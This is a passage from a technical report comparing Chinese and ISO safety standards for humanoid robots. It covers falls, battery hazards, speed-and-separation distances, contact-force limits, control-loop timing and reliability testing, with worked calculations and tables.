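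The two standards could easily conflict if separate groups draft them. The electrical standard might require a conventional emergency stop that cuts power, while the mechanical one might require that the robot not fall on people. A manufacturer could struggle to meet both. The standards would avoid this if they shared one clause on the safe state of a balancing robot, specifying what it must do when somebody presses the emergency stop, when the battery runs out and when the balance controller fails. The draft texts, when they appear, will show whether the committee has recognized the problem.

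The national standards of October 2026 are further along but seem to offer less on this subject. Economic Information Daily's *首批人形机器人国家标准发布 越疆参与起草两项标准* (2026) identifies the motion-control part as GB/T 48317.4-2026. In Beijing Daily's interview about that part, E Lei discussed walking speed and how quickly the robot must sense and compute its movements. China Central Television's summary of the series mentions the robot's structure, its system architecture and key functions such as perception and decision-making. Neither the Beijing Daily article nor the broadcaster's summary mentions a rule on falls or emergency stops. The full texts may contain one, but it would be voluntary and take effect only in April 2027.

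Performance rules such as the timing limits in the motion-control standard can still make falls less likely, because a robot that senses a stumble late will also correct it late. These limits do not help once the motors have lost power.

Chinese experts led the development of an international standard for the locomotion of legged robots, ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots — Part 5* (2026), or ISO 18646-5. China Central Television's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026) calls it the world's first international standard for legged robots. According to the broadcaster, the standard covers stairs, slopes and obstacles because a robot that walks well on flat ground may do badly elsewhere. A buyer could use such tests to compare how well two robots handle a staircase. Good results would not prove that a robot is safe, because it could do well on every test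 and still collapse onto its owner when the battery fails.

### Electrical and battery hazards

An electrician can isolate a factory arm from the building's power with a switch, but a humanoid carries its battery inside its body. An emergency stop can disconnect the motors while leaving the battery charged. A one-kilowatt-hour pack stores 3.6 million joules, more than 7,000 times the energy of the fall calculated above.

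The battery normally releases most of that energy slowly, as current. But a lithium-ion cell that is overheated, overcharged or damaged can enter thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up chemical reactions that produce more heat. A resulting fire can spread to neighbouring cells. This is more likely in a humanoid than in a desk computer because a humanoid can fall on its own battery. The damage may not show at once, so a robot that gets up after a fall could catch fire later while charging in an empty room. A standard could address this by requiring a crush test for the pack, a record of hard falls and an inspection before the next charge.

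Electric shock is the more traditional hazard. The charger connects to the mains, and a fall or repeated bending of a cable can damage insulation and expose a live part. A technician may also need to open the robot with the battery still connected. Established electrical standards cover insulation, earthing and warning labels, and can supply much of what the Chinese standard needs.

They will find less to borrow on how the battery protects itself. A battery management system measures the voltage, current and temperature of the cells and disconnects them when a reading becomes dangerous. This works well on a parked scooter, but on a walking humanoid it amounts to a category 0 stop. For example, a robot that stumbles may draw a large current as its motors try to recover. If the battery management system treats that current as a fault, it will cut the power while the robot needs it to stay upright.

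A suitable rule would set the order of the robot's actions when its battery runs low or develops a fault. At low charge, the robot should sit down while it still has the energy. If a cell starts to overheat, the robot should first move away from people, then lower itself, then disconnect the battery. Some faults, such as a short circuit, may require disconnecting the battery within milliseconds, and the robot will then fall unless it has a second power supply. During a battery change, the robot also needs to be in a stable posture or have another pack that keeps it balanced.

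In interview excerpts that China Daily published in March 2026, committee leaders Liang Liang and Jiang Lei called for standards on managing humanoids' batteries and on the safety and reliability of their hardware. They said safety standards were the most pressing need, but gave no limits or tests for batteries. The proposed electrical standard is the obvious place for such rules, although its title does not show whether it will include them. ISO 12100 lists flames and explosions as thermal hazards, separately from electrical ones, so a drafter who followed that division strictly could leave battery fires to another document.

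### ISO 25785-1

ISO 25785-1 is the international standard most relevant to falls. Its published scope covers robots that travel on the ground and have "actively controlled stability", meaning they must actively balance, whatever their number of legs, wheels or arms.

The draft's scope therefore depends on whether a robot must actively balance, regardless of whether it looks human. The draft can apply to a four-legged robot or a two-wheeled balancing robot, but not to a humanoid torso on a wide, stable base. China's proposed standards, by contrast, are for humanoids. If they also cover humanoids on stable bases, the drafters will need separate clauses for robots that fall over when switched off and those that do not.

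The draft is meant to cover all significant hazards when people use the robot as intended or misuse it in specified ways that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. In principle, these hazards include falls as well as electrical and battery hazards. Foreseeable misuse could include a worker leaning on a standing robot or hanging a heavy bag on its arm.

It applies only in industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For other places it points to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes:

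- robots whose speed and direction are solely under the control of a driver or operator, and robots that follow a purely mechanical guide;
- robots that people ride or wear, such as exoskeletons;
- road vehicles, and machines that fly or travel on or under water;
- commercial and industrial floor-cleaning robots.

The exclusion of operator-controlled robots matters most for humanoids. Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German manufacturing research institute, allows for teleoperation in its description of a humanoid. A remote operator usually steers while the robot's own software keeps it balanced. If that software fails, the robot falls the same way whether or not an operator is steering. The word "solely" gives drafters some flexibility, because a robot that can also choose its own path would still be in scope.

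The ISO standard's scope also excludes hazards connected with extreme climates, strong magnetic fields, vertical surfaces, underground and nuclear sites, explosive atmospheres, special hygiene rules, and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. People would particularly like robots to do several of these kinds of work. The exclusions may also affect MIIT's planned standard for two-legged robots in electrical substations. Substations are closed to the public, but if their magnetic fields count as strong, the ISO standard would not cover the hazards those fields cause, and the Chinese drafters would have to write those rules themselves.

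A comment period on the document's working draft ended on 21 June 2025, according to a listing of the ISO project. The document has since become a committee draft, which the national bodies on ISO's robotics committee review. According to Novanta, the next stages are comments and a vote across ISO, then final approval and publication. Europe also plans to adopt the text. The German standards body, DIN, lists the project as *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, with the planned European number prEN ISO 25785-1 and a start date of 9 January 2026. If the EU later cites the adopted standard in its Official Journal, following it could bring the presumption of conformity that ISO 13482 can already give. Chinese exporters would then have a strong reason to follow it, even if China's own standards differed.

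### What the working group has said

Working Group 12 of ISO's robotics committee is writing the standard. Its members have said more in public about how they work than about what a falling robot must do. Novanta, which participates in the group and its smaller writing teams, says the central question is how to design safety systems for machines that can lose stability, but does not say which stop categories or postures the draft allows. According to Novanta, the group wants to avoid overly prescriptive requirements by defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers choose the technical means.

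Outcome-based requirements suit a field where designs change quickly. A rule that every robot must kneel within two seconds of a stop would be easy to test, but it would make no sense for a robot that has no knees or can fold itself into a stable crouch. However, a requirement such as "the robot shall not injure people when it stops" does not specify what a laboratory should measure. One manufacturer might test a robot standing still on a flat floor, another might cut the power mid-step on a ramp, and both could report a pass.

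The draft will probably need to include some numbers or refer to test methods that contain them. The IEEE group recommended quantifiable measures of stability, test methods, and work on how robots behave when they fall, according to The Robot Report. Prather and Keller suggest that ASTM International lead on test methods, the IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. This division makes sense if the three organisations keep to the same timetable, but if ISO finishes first, its thresholds may lack an agreed test.

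ISO 25785-1 will not apply in a shopping centre or a hotel lobby, although press coverage has sometimes overstated its scope. Werner said in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* that the initiative would address interactions with people in workplaces and public settings. He expected ISO 25785-1 to set criteria for risk assessment, operational safety and collaboration between people and robots.

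ISO also plans to develop a separate, later Part 2 on integrating these robots into industrial applications. Part 1 covers the robot and its systems. When a factory puts a humanoid beside a press, the robot's manufacturer cannot determine alone whether the robot could fall into the press or onto the control panel, or how picking up a heavier tool would affect its balance. Someone must also decide whether the press's emergency stop should stop the humanoid too, and whether the humanoid should then stay standing or go down. A factory that buys a robot built to Part 1 may still have to answer these questions through its own risk assessment.

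### Incidents

Several robots fell at a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing in April 2025. According to Reuters, one fell at the starting line, and another hit a railing after a few metres and caused its human operator to fall. ISO 25785-1 would not have applied even if it had been finished, because a road race is not an industrial environment. A racing robot is also hard to fit into any of the personal care robot types in ISO 13482. China had no national standard for humanoids at the time. Its new motion-control standard would give such a robot voluntary performance targets. The proposed mechanical standard could become the first binding Chinese rule on such a collision if it covers instability and applies to robots at public events.

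CNBC reported in November 2025 that Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the US humanoid maker Figure AI, had sued the company for dismissing him after he raised safety concerns. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep (about 6 mm) in a steel refrigerator door while malfunctioning. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

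If the gash happened as Gruendel described, the main hazard was uncontrolled arm movement, and an emergency stop would have had to stop the arm without making the robot fall on anyone nearby. Once finished, ISO 25785-1 could apply to a balancing robot in a workplace closed to the public, unless an operator alone controlled its travel. Until then, the general principles of ISO 12100 are the closest international guidance. China's proposed standards would matter only if the company wanted to sell the robot there.

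## Speed, distance and contact force near people

A humanoid that stays upright can still hurt people by walking into them or hitting them with an arm. China's new motion-control standard gives one figure for this hazard, a suggested maximum speed of 0.5 m/s when the robot approaches a person. That is about half an adult's strolling pace, according to Beijing Daily. Engineers following the international standards work out an acceptable speed from the distance to the person or the force of a possible collision, rather than applying a single limit to all robots near people.

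### A recommendation in a voluntary standard

Beijing Daily called the figure both a "suggested maximum speed" and a "safety red line". The standard is voluntary, so "suggested" is the accurate description.

The clause itself is probably a recommendation too. China's rules for drafting standards, GB/T 1.1, allow 建议 ("suggest") as an alternative to 宜 ("should"). But the article does not quote the speed clause, so its verb could be 应 ("shall").

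A care home that orders robots "conforming to GB/T 48317.4" may get robots that exceed the 0.5 m/s limit, because the limit is a recommendation and a robot can conform without meeting it. To be sure of the limit, the care home has to write it into the contract.

It would also have to specify how close a person must be before the speed limit applies. Neither Beijing Daily nor China Central Television's *人形机器人如何动得稳干得好* (2026) mentions this distance, a limit on contact force, a warning signal or a rule for handing over objects. The broadcaster reported only that a robot's speed and power should drop below safe levels near people. Without a distance, a laboratory cannot test the speed limit, because it does not know whether to measure the robot's speed three metres or thirty centimetres from the person.

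Beijing Daily also described the 0.5 m/s figure as a walking pace. If the clause covers only walking, a robot could approach at that speed while its hand moves forward much faster.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

*Humanoid robots* (Hoffmann, 2024), a lecture series at the Czech Technical University in Prague, lists four ways for people and robots to work together. The robot can stop and stay still while a person is near, or a person can guide it by hand. It can keep far enough away to stop before contact (speed and separation monitoring), or it can keep any contact gentle (power and force limiting). A humanoid that walks around by itself will mostly depend on the last two.

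Speed and separation monitoring requires a minimum distance between the person and the nearest dangerous part of the robot. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 on collaborative robots, gives a formula for it. When speeds stay constant until the robot brakes, the formula is:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S is the minimum distance.
- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. Engineers use 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, if the system does not measure it.
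- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot is still.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
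- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the robot's own position.

Suppose a humanoid walks at 0.5 m/s towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. It reacts in 0.1 seconds and slows down at 1.25 m/s². It then needs 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4 seconds to stop and covers 0.5² ÷ (2 × 1.25) = 0.1 m while braking. Before the last three terms, the distance is:

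1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.95 m

At 1 m/s, the walking speed the Chinese standard requires a robot to be able to reach, the distance is 1.94 m. It more than doubles because the stopping time doubles and the braking distance quadruples. The table shows both cases and the effects of a slower reaction and of gentler braking.

| Robot's speed | Reaction time | Deceleration | Person covers | Robot covers before braking | Robot covers while braking | Total |
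|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.25 m/s² | 0.80 m | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.95 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.25 m/s² | 1.44 m | 0.10 m | 0.40 m | 1.94 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.25 m/s² | 1.12 m | 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 1.37 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.625 m/s² | 1.44 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 1.69 m |

The person covers most of the distance in every row, so even a slow robot needs quick sensors and good brakes. If the two position errors and the intrusion distance add up to 0.3 m, the first result rises from 0.95 m to 1.25 m.

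The formula can also be used to roughly estimate the distance, which accounts of the Chinese figure omit. A robot walking at 1 m/s needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s. In that half second it covers 0.4 m and the person covers 0.8 m. If 0.95 m must then remain between them so that the robot can still stop, it has to detect the person from at least 2.15 m away. In Beijing Daily's example, a robot carries a cup of water two metres to somebody in a chair. Under these assumptions, it would have to walk slowly the whole way.

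### Where the distance formula fits humanoids badly

The stopping time and braking distance come from measurements, and ISO 10218-1, the ISO standard for industrial robots, includes a method for measuring both. An arm bolted to the floor stops in nearly the same way each time for a given load, speed and reach. A two-legged robot's stop also depends on which foot is on the ground and how slippery the floor is. If it must stop within 0.4 seconds, it has time for about one step, and braking too hard could tip it over. A manufacturer should therefore include stops in the middle of a step in its measurements and use the longest stop it records.

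The formula also leaves out falls. A robot 1.6 m tall that stops 0.95 m away from a person could still fall onto them, so the distance may have to account for the robot's height too.

Under the formula, a humanoid may be able to do little in small rooms. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a robot half a metre wide has half a metre on each side. Unless the system can measure that people are standing still or walking away, it has to assume that anyone nearby could turn towards it at 1.6 m/s, so the robot would keep stopping. If it slowed to 0.1 m/s instead, the formula would give about 0.3 m, but the robot would take 20 seconds to cross a two-metre room.

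Speed and separation monitoring also cannot cover the handover in the cup example, because the robot's hand has to come close to the person's. The robot could use this method while it walks over, stop, and then extend its arm under power and force limiting. A standard on handovers would need to specify when the robot may switch between the two methods, and what it does if the person pulls the cup or grabs the arm.

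### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard it may be. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds. In transient contact, the robot hits a part of the body that can move away, and the force lasts a fraction of a second. In quasi-static contact, it traps the body part against something, such as a wall, and keeps pressing. For most of the body, the limit for a brief hit is twice the limit for trapping. On the chest, the limits are 280 N and 140 N. (A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of 14 kg.)

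The force limits vary by body part. They allow 220 N of steady force on the thigh but only 65 N on the face, and the specification gives no higher allowance for brief hits to the face or skull. A robot must also meet separate pressure limits, which come from tests of when adult volunteers began to feel pain. For example, a force of 167 N on the breastbone is well below the force limit, but if it comes from a hard edge with an area of half a square centimetre, the pressure is about 334 N/cm², which exceeds the limit of 240 N/cm² for a brief hit there.

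Engineers can estimate the force of a brief hit with a simple model. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring is the soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, all the energy of their relative movement is in the spring:

½μv² = F²/(2k), so F = v·√(μk)

Here v is the speed at which the two approach each other, k is the stiffness of the body part and F is the peak force. The term μ is the reduced mass, which combines the effective mass of the body part, m_H, with that of the robot, m_R:

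μ = (m_H × m_R) ÷ (m_H + m_R)

For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 40 kg. If a robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kg hits the chest at 0.5 m/s, the reduced mass is 4.44 kg and the force is:

0.5 × √(4.44 × 25,000) ≈ 167 N

If a rigid 60 kg robot walks into the same person at the same speed, the reduced mass is 24 kg and the force is:

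0.5 × √(24 × 25,000) ≈ 387 N

The arm stays well below the 280 N limit, while the whole body exceeds it by more than a third. The next table repeats the calculation for other parts of the body, all at 0.5 m/s.

| Body part | Stiffness | Effective mass | Limit for a brief hit | Force from 5 kg | Force from 60 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 280 N | 167 N | 387 N |
| Abdomen | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 220 N | 105 N | 245 N |
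| Upper arm and elbow | 30 N/mm | 3 kg | 300 N | 119 N | 146 N |
| Hand and fingers | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 280 N | 100 N | 106 N |
| Lower leg | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 260 N | 265 N | 707 N |

The robot's mass matters a great deal when it hits the trunk or legs, but hardly at all when it hits a hand or an upper arm, because these are light and the robot pushes them aside. A walking robot's foot or knee is likely to hit the shin, where even 5 kg is slightly too much at this speed.

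These are the 2016 values. ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2 in 2025, so a company designing an application today should take its limits from that standard.

### One speed for light and heavy robots

With the chest values, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s keeps the force below 280 N only if its effective mass is less than about 18 kg. The 5 kg arm could move at up to 0.84 m/s, while the rigid 60 kg body would have to stay below 0.36 m/s. The Chinese figure of 0.5 m/s is therefore stricter than necessary for the arm and too lenient for the body.

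Carrying a load also increases the contact force. Another of the new Chinese standards recommends that humanoids be able to move objects of 15 kg or more, according to Beijing Daily. If the 5 kg arm holds a 15 kg box, its effective mass rises to 20 kg and the force on the chest to about 289 N, slightly over the limit. Arm movement can also push the force over the limit. If the robot walks at 0.5 m/s and reaches forward at another 0.5 m/s, its empty hand hits at 1 m/s with a force of 333 N.

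Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told China Central Television that companies' humanoids differ greatly in size and performance. He was arguing for national standards, but this variety is also a reason to limit force, or to make speed limits depend on mass, rather than set one speed limit for every robot.

Speed is, however, much easier to measure than contact force. A buyer can check it with a camera and marks on the floor, whereas a force test needs a special instrument with a spring and a pressure-sensitive film. Lower speed also helps in both formulas. A limit of 0.5 m/s would be useful as a simple upper bound alongside a force limit.

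### What the force model leaves out

The whole-body result depends heavily on the assumption that the robot is rigid. A real humanoid's joints yield, so less than its full mass may take part in the first moments of a collision. ISO/TS 15066 defines effective mass as half the mass of a robot's moving parts, plus the load. That rule suits an arm on a fixed base better than a robot that moves as a whole. But even with 30 kg instead of 60 kg, the force on the chest is about 327 N, so the conclusion is the same for either mass.

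Padding changes the result more. If the robot's chest has a layer as soft as the human chest, the two act like springs in series, with half the stiffness of the human chest alone. The force from the 60 kg body then falls from 387 N to about 274 N, just below the limit. A very thin layer would help less, since the robot would compress it fully and then hit the person with the hard surface beneath.

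The model also assumes that nothing keeps pushing after the impact. A walking robot may keep pushing for a moment because it is mid-step, or because its controller treats the contact as a disturbance and tries to restore balance. The model is of no use for trapping, because the force on a person pinned against a wall depends on motor strength and how quickly the robot detects the contact. That force can exceed 140 N even when the robot is barely moving.

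Finally, v is the relative speed between the robot and the person. If the robot keeps to 0.5 m/s but a person steps towards it at 0.3 m/s, they meet at 0.8 m/s, and the force from the 5 kg arm rises from 167 N to 267 N.

### Why ISO judges the whole application

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does not use the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that collaboration depends on the application, not on the robot alone, so only an application can be validated as collaborative. ISO defines an application as the robot with its gripper or other tool, the objects it handles, its task program and the machinery around it. A collaborative task is a part of the robot's work in which it shares a safeguarded space with a person.

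The calculations above show why this is sensible. An arm moving at the same speed can be acceptable when empty and unacceptable when carrying a 15 kg box. A screwdriver in the robot's hand would leave the force about the same but concentrate it on a tiny area. A table behind the person would mean that the arm traps them instead of hitting them briefly, which would halve the permitted force. The manufacturer cannot know the load, the tool or the surroundings when it sells the robot.

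ISO therefore divides the work between the manufacturer and the integrator, the company that sets up the robot for a particular job. Under ISO 10218-1, the manufacturer provides functions such as speed monitoring, limits on stopping distance and force limiting. Under ISO 10218-2, the integrator decides how to use them and checks the finished application. A separate device, such as a wall-mounted scanner that signals the robot when somebody enters the room, can also provide some of the protection.

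This division between manufacturer and integrator works well for an arm that packs the same boxes all year, but it works less well as a robot's tasks become more varied. A general-purpose humanoid might fold towels in the morning and cut vegetables in the afternoon, and no integrator will check the kitchen in between. One solution is to let the robot do only tasks that somebody has already checked, with listed tools and loads. Another is to check it for the worst tool and the heaviest load, which would make it slow at everything. The robot could also stop whenever it holds an object it does not recognise and a person is near, but then safety depends on how well it recognises objects.

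The definitions in ISO 10218-1 also fit humanoids awkwardly. A "manipulator" is a jointed mechanism such as an arm, and its mass is the mass of its moving parts. A "mobile platform" provides locomotion and carries the manipulator. A humanoid's legs fit the definition of a platform, so an engineer could reasonably leave them, and perhaps the torso, out of the manipulator's mass. The contact formula would then give 167 N even though a heavy moving body is also behind the manipulator in the collision. ISO 10218-1 does not address this problem because it excludes the hazards of mobility.

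A new test in the 2025 edition has a similar problem. It measures the maximum force per manipulator for one of the edition's two classes of robot. Two humanoid arms that are each weak enough on their own could still trap a person between them, so a standard for humanoids should test the arms together.

As the press describes it, the Chinese speed limit applies to the robot regardless of its tool, load or surroundings. This makes the limit simpler to use in homes, where there is no integrator, but a robot can comply with it while carrying scissors or a pot of boiling soup.

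### Contact in homes and care

The ISO/TS 15066 limits are for working adults, and ISO 10218 excludes robots that lift or carry people. Yet according to Xinhua, the Chinese proposal for a mandatory standard on ethical design is a response to the spread of humanoids into family companionship, elderly care and childcare. A small child's face may be level with a humanoid's hands, and the face has the lowest limit. Elderly people may bruise or break a bone at forces that a healthy adult would hardly notice, and an otherwise harmless push may make them fall.

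ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, covers these settings but has no comparable table of force limits, so the manufacturer has to justify its own. It treats collisions with people and harmful contact during intended interaction as hazards that the manufacturer must assess and reduce. Measures for reducing them include low weight, soft or rounded surfaces, and control functions that limit speed and force or detect people nearby. The introduction to the 2014 edition leaves more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women to later editions.

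The wider scope of the coming second edition will do little to make contact safer if manufacturers still have no agreed limits for vulnerable people. They would probably keep using the workplace limits, perhaps with a safety margin of their own choosing. Better limits will be hard to set quickly because researchers cannot ethically test how much force hurts a child.

Some care tasks also require contact. Lifting a 60 kg person takes about 590 N, or 295 N for each of the robot's arms if they share the load equally. The workplace limit for steady force on the back is 210 N, so a robot that kept to it could not lift the person. But if each arm supports the person over 200 cm², the average pressure is about 1.5 N/cm², far below the pressure limits. For lifting, a standard needs rules on pressure, support for the head and joints, and what the robot does if it loses power while holding somebody.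 The ethics proposal addresses consent by requiring users to confirm intimate physical contact.

Most of the international texts are already voluntary standards in China. In 2018 it adopted ISO/TS 15066 as GB/T 36008 and ISO 13482 as GB/T 36530, so Chinese manufacturers could use the force limits years before the first humanoid standard appeared. The proposed mandatory standard on mechanical safety is the obvious place to make some of these limits binding. Its drafters could adopt the workplace limits for factories fairly easily. For homes, they would have to either wait for better data or set cautious limits now. Cautious limits might keep the heaviest robots out of homes until manufacturers make them lighter or softer.

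## Reliability thresholds and how they are tested

Limits on distance and contact force protect people only if the robot's sensors, software and motors work when needed. China's six national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, contain thresholds for computing speed, walking, accuracy and grasping. These mostly measure how well a robot does its job. Published accounts of the standards mention no limit on how often a protective function may fail.

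### The thresholds

*首批人形机器人技术国标立项* (Hua, 2025) reported that the secretariat of the national robot standardisation committee coordinated the work when the technical series was approved in April 2025. The robot maker UBTech led the part on manipulation. Pang Jianxin, a vice-president of the company, said that buyers and regulators had no technical standards for accepting or supervising humanoids.

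Motion control is part 4 of the GB/T 48317 series, so decision-making and manipulation are presumably parts 3 and 5. The thresholds in the table come from Beijing Daily, which quotes the standards' verb for only three of them.

| Ability | Threshold | Subject of the standard | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the robot's reading of its own body | At least 200 times a second (200 Hz) | Motion control | Not quoted |
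| Computing whole-body motion | Cycle of 20 ms or less | Motion control | Shall (应) |
| Controlling each joint | Cycle of 1 ms or less | Motion control | Should (宜) |
| Steady walking on flat ground without a load | Top speed of at least 1 m/s | Motion control | Not quoted |
| Extracting and fusing information | At least 95% accuracy | Decision-making and planning | Not quoted |
| Grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% success | Manipulation | Not quoted |
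| Grasping a fragile or deformable object | At least 85% success | Manipulation | Not quoted |
| Moving a heavy object to a set place | 15 kg or more | Manipulation | Should (宜) |

The newspaper first uses "should" for the 15 kg figure in the last row, then writes that robots "must reach" it. "Should" is the standards' own term, so the figure is probably a recommendation, and a robot that lifts only 10 kg could still conform.

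### What the timing figures do for balance

A walking robot repeats a control loop many times a second. Sensors in its joints and torso measure its posture. The whole-body software then works out how every joint should move next, and a controller at each joint adjusts the motor to produce that movement. The three timing thresholds apply to these stages.

At 200 Hz, the robot gets a new reading of its body every 5 ms. E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center told Beijing Daily that a humanoid running below this rate can hardly move, or moves awkwardly. The joint controllers run faster because the load on a knee changes within milliseconds when a foot lands.

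The 20 ms limit determines how old the robot's plan can get. At 1 m/s, a robot travels 2 cm in that time. It also keeps tipping. If the robot is treated as a weight on top of a stick 0.8 m long, a fall that has begun grows by a factor of e^(t/τ), where t is the time without correction and τ is:

τ = √(0.8 m ÷ 9.81 m/s²) ≈ 0.29 s

The lean grows by about 7% in 20 ms and 42% in 100 ms, and doubles in 200 ms. A robot that replans every 20 ms has many chances to correct a stumble while it is still small.

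A robot can meet every threshold and still take longer than any single cycle to respond, however. If somebody bumps it just after a sensor reading, the next reading may come 5 ms later and just miss the start of a planning cycle. The robot then waits up to 20 ms for the next cycle, needs another 20 ms to compute, and takes 1 ms to pass the result to the joints. It could therefore respond 46 ms after the bump, by which time it has moved 4.6 cm and its lean has grown by 17%. Camera images usually take longer to process, so the delay in reacting to a person who steps in front of the robot could be much greater.

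It also matters whether the limit applies to every cycle or to the average. A robot that replans every 20 ms completes 180,000 cycles an hour. If 99.9% of them finish on time, 180 are late, and a few late cycles in a row could cause a fall. A safety requirement would cap the delay in any cycle and specify what the robot does when a cycle exceeds it.

### What a 90% success rate means

If a robot has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step of a ten-step task, independently of the other steps, it completes the whole task only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 85% per step, it completes the task about 20% of the time. To complete nine tasks in ten, it would need a success rate of almost 99% at every step.

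Retries greatly improve reliability. A robot that may try each step twice succeeds at 99% of the steps and completes 90% of the tasks. It can try again after dropping a cardboard box on the table, but not after breaking a glass or spilling hot tea on someone's lap. The lower threshold for fragile objects therefore applies where a failure is hardest to undo.

The number of attempts also affects how reliably a test separates good robots from weaker ones. If a laboratory gives a robot ten attempts and requires nine successes, a robot with a true success rate of 80% has a 38% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 90% has a 26% chance of failing. With a hundred attempts and a pass mark of ninety, the 80% robot would pass less than 1% of the time. Beijing Daily does not mention how many attempts the standard requires or which objects the robot must grasp.

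These percentages measure task reliability and are a poor guide to safety, since a robot that never drops a box may still have a broken emergency stop. The 95% figure for information is the most likely to be mistaken for a safety measure. If one person walked past every minute, a robot that detected people with 95% accuracy would miss about three an hour.

### How engineers grade safety functions

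Functional safety uses a much stricter scale, based on dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves a protective function unable to work when needed. It does not always cause an injury. For example, a broken emergency stop button may injure nobody if no one needs it while it is broken.

ISO 13849-1, the main international standard on the safety-related parts of machine control systems, divides the scale into five performance levels, from a to e. China has adopted it as the recommended standard GB/T 16855.1. The last column below applies the levels to 17,000 robots, each assumed to work 2,000 hours a year. Chinese makers shipped roughly that many humanoids in 2025, according to Guo (2026) in *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*.

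| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures of one safety function per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 340 to 3,400 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 102 to 340 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 34 to 102 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 to 34 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.34 to 3.4 |

An engineer first decides which level a function needs. ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree with three questions: how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. For a 60 kg humanoid that works all day beside nimble factory staff, the answers could be serious, often and yes, which leads to level d. If the same robot works beside a frail person who cannot get out of the way, the last answer becomes no and the result is level e. A care robot may therefore need more reliable protective functions than a factory robot.

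The engineer then checks whether the design reaches that level. The calculation depends on how long the components last before failing dangerously, how many of their faults the system detects, and how the circuit is arranged. In a category 3 arrangement, for example, no single fault may disable the function. An emergency stop with two separate circuits can meet this condition, because one still works if a wire in the other breaks. The engineer must also show that a shared cause, such as overheating, is unlikely to disable both.

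The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, required performance level d with category 3 unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions and divides robots into two classes. Class I covers robots with a manipulator of at most 10 kg, a top speed of 0.25 m/s and a maximum force of 50 N, and some of their safety functions may have lower levels. All other robots belong to class II, where level d remains the norm. An arm that moves at 0.5 m/s, the top speed China suggests for humanoids approaching people, would be too fast for class I.

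Level d is harder to reach for a humanoid than for a fixed arm, because more parts have to work. If a scanner, a safety controller and the switch that cuts motor power have a combined rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a fixed arm that only needs to stop would be at level d. A humanoid may have to kneel before its power goes off, which also requires its leg joints to work. Twelve leg joints, each with a rate of 10⁻⁷, would raise the total to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level c. This total excludes the balance software. If that software uses a trained neural network, ISO 13849-1 has no method for calculating the network's dangerous failure rate.

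### Whether a Chinese humanoid standard limits failures

No account of the six national standards mentions a performance level, an equivalent failure rate, or a mean time between failures (MTBF), the average working time from one fault to the next. The closest Chinese standard on safety functions is GB/T 36530, which adopts ISO 13482. It sets performance levels for personal care robots by robot type and safety function, including stability control. However, it is voluntary, and its robot types do not include a general-purpose humanoid. The proposed mandatory standard on mechanical safety could extend the same approach to humanoids.

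For MTBF there is a local draft. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association asked for comments on *人形机器人平均无故障工作时间测试与评定*, a test of humanoids' mean time between failures. It sets a target of at least 1,000 hours. A robot that works 2,000 hours a year would break down about twice a year at that rate. An association's standard is voluntary, and this one would not apply nationwide, but the draft shows in unusual detail what a reliability test for humanoids could look like:

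1. The laboratory picks robots at random from one batch that has passed factory inspection. It needs at least two, or one if production is small. The recommended sample is 10% of the batch, up to 20 robots.
2. The robots do typical work for their intended use, such as fitting parts in a car factory or helping elderly people. In many of the settings the test includes disturbances such as people bumping into them and network failures.
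3. Under the draft's usual plan, they must together complete 1.61 times the target, or 1,610 hours, without a single countable fault. For two robots that is 805 hours each, and for ten it is 161.
4. Testers weight faults by severity. A minor fault counts as 0.2, an ordinary one as 0.5, a serious one as 1 and a fatal one as 10. A fault that endangers safety or writes off the robot ends the test at once.

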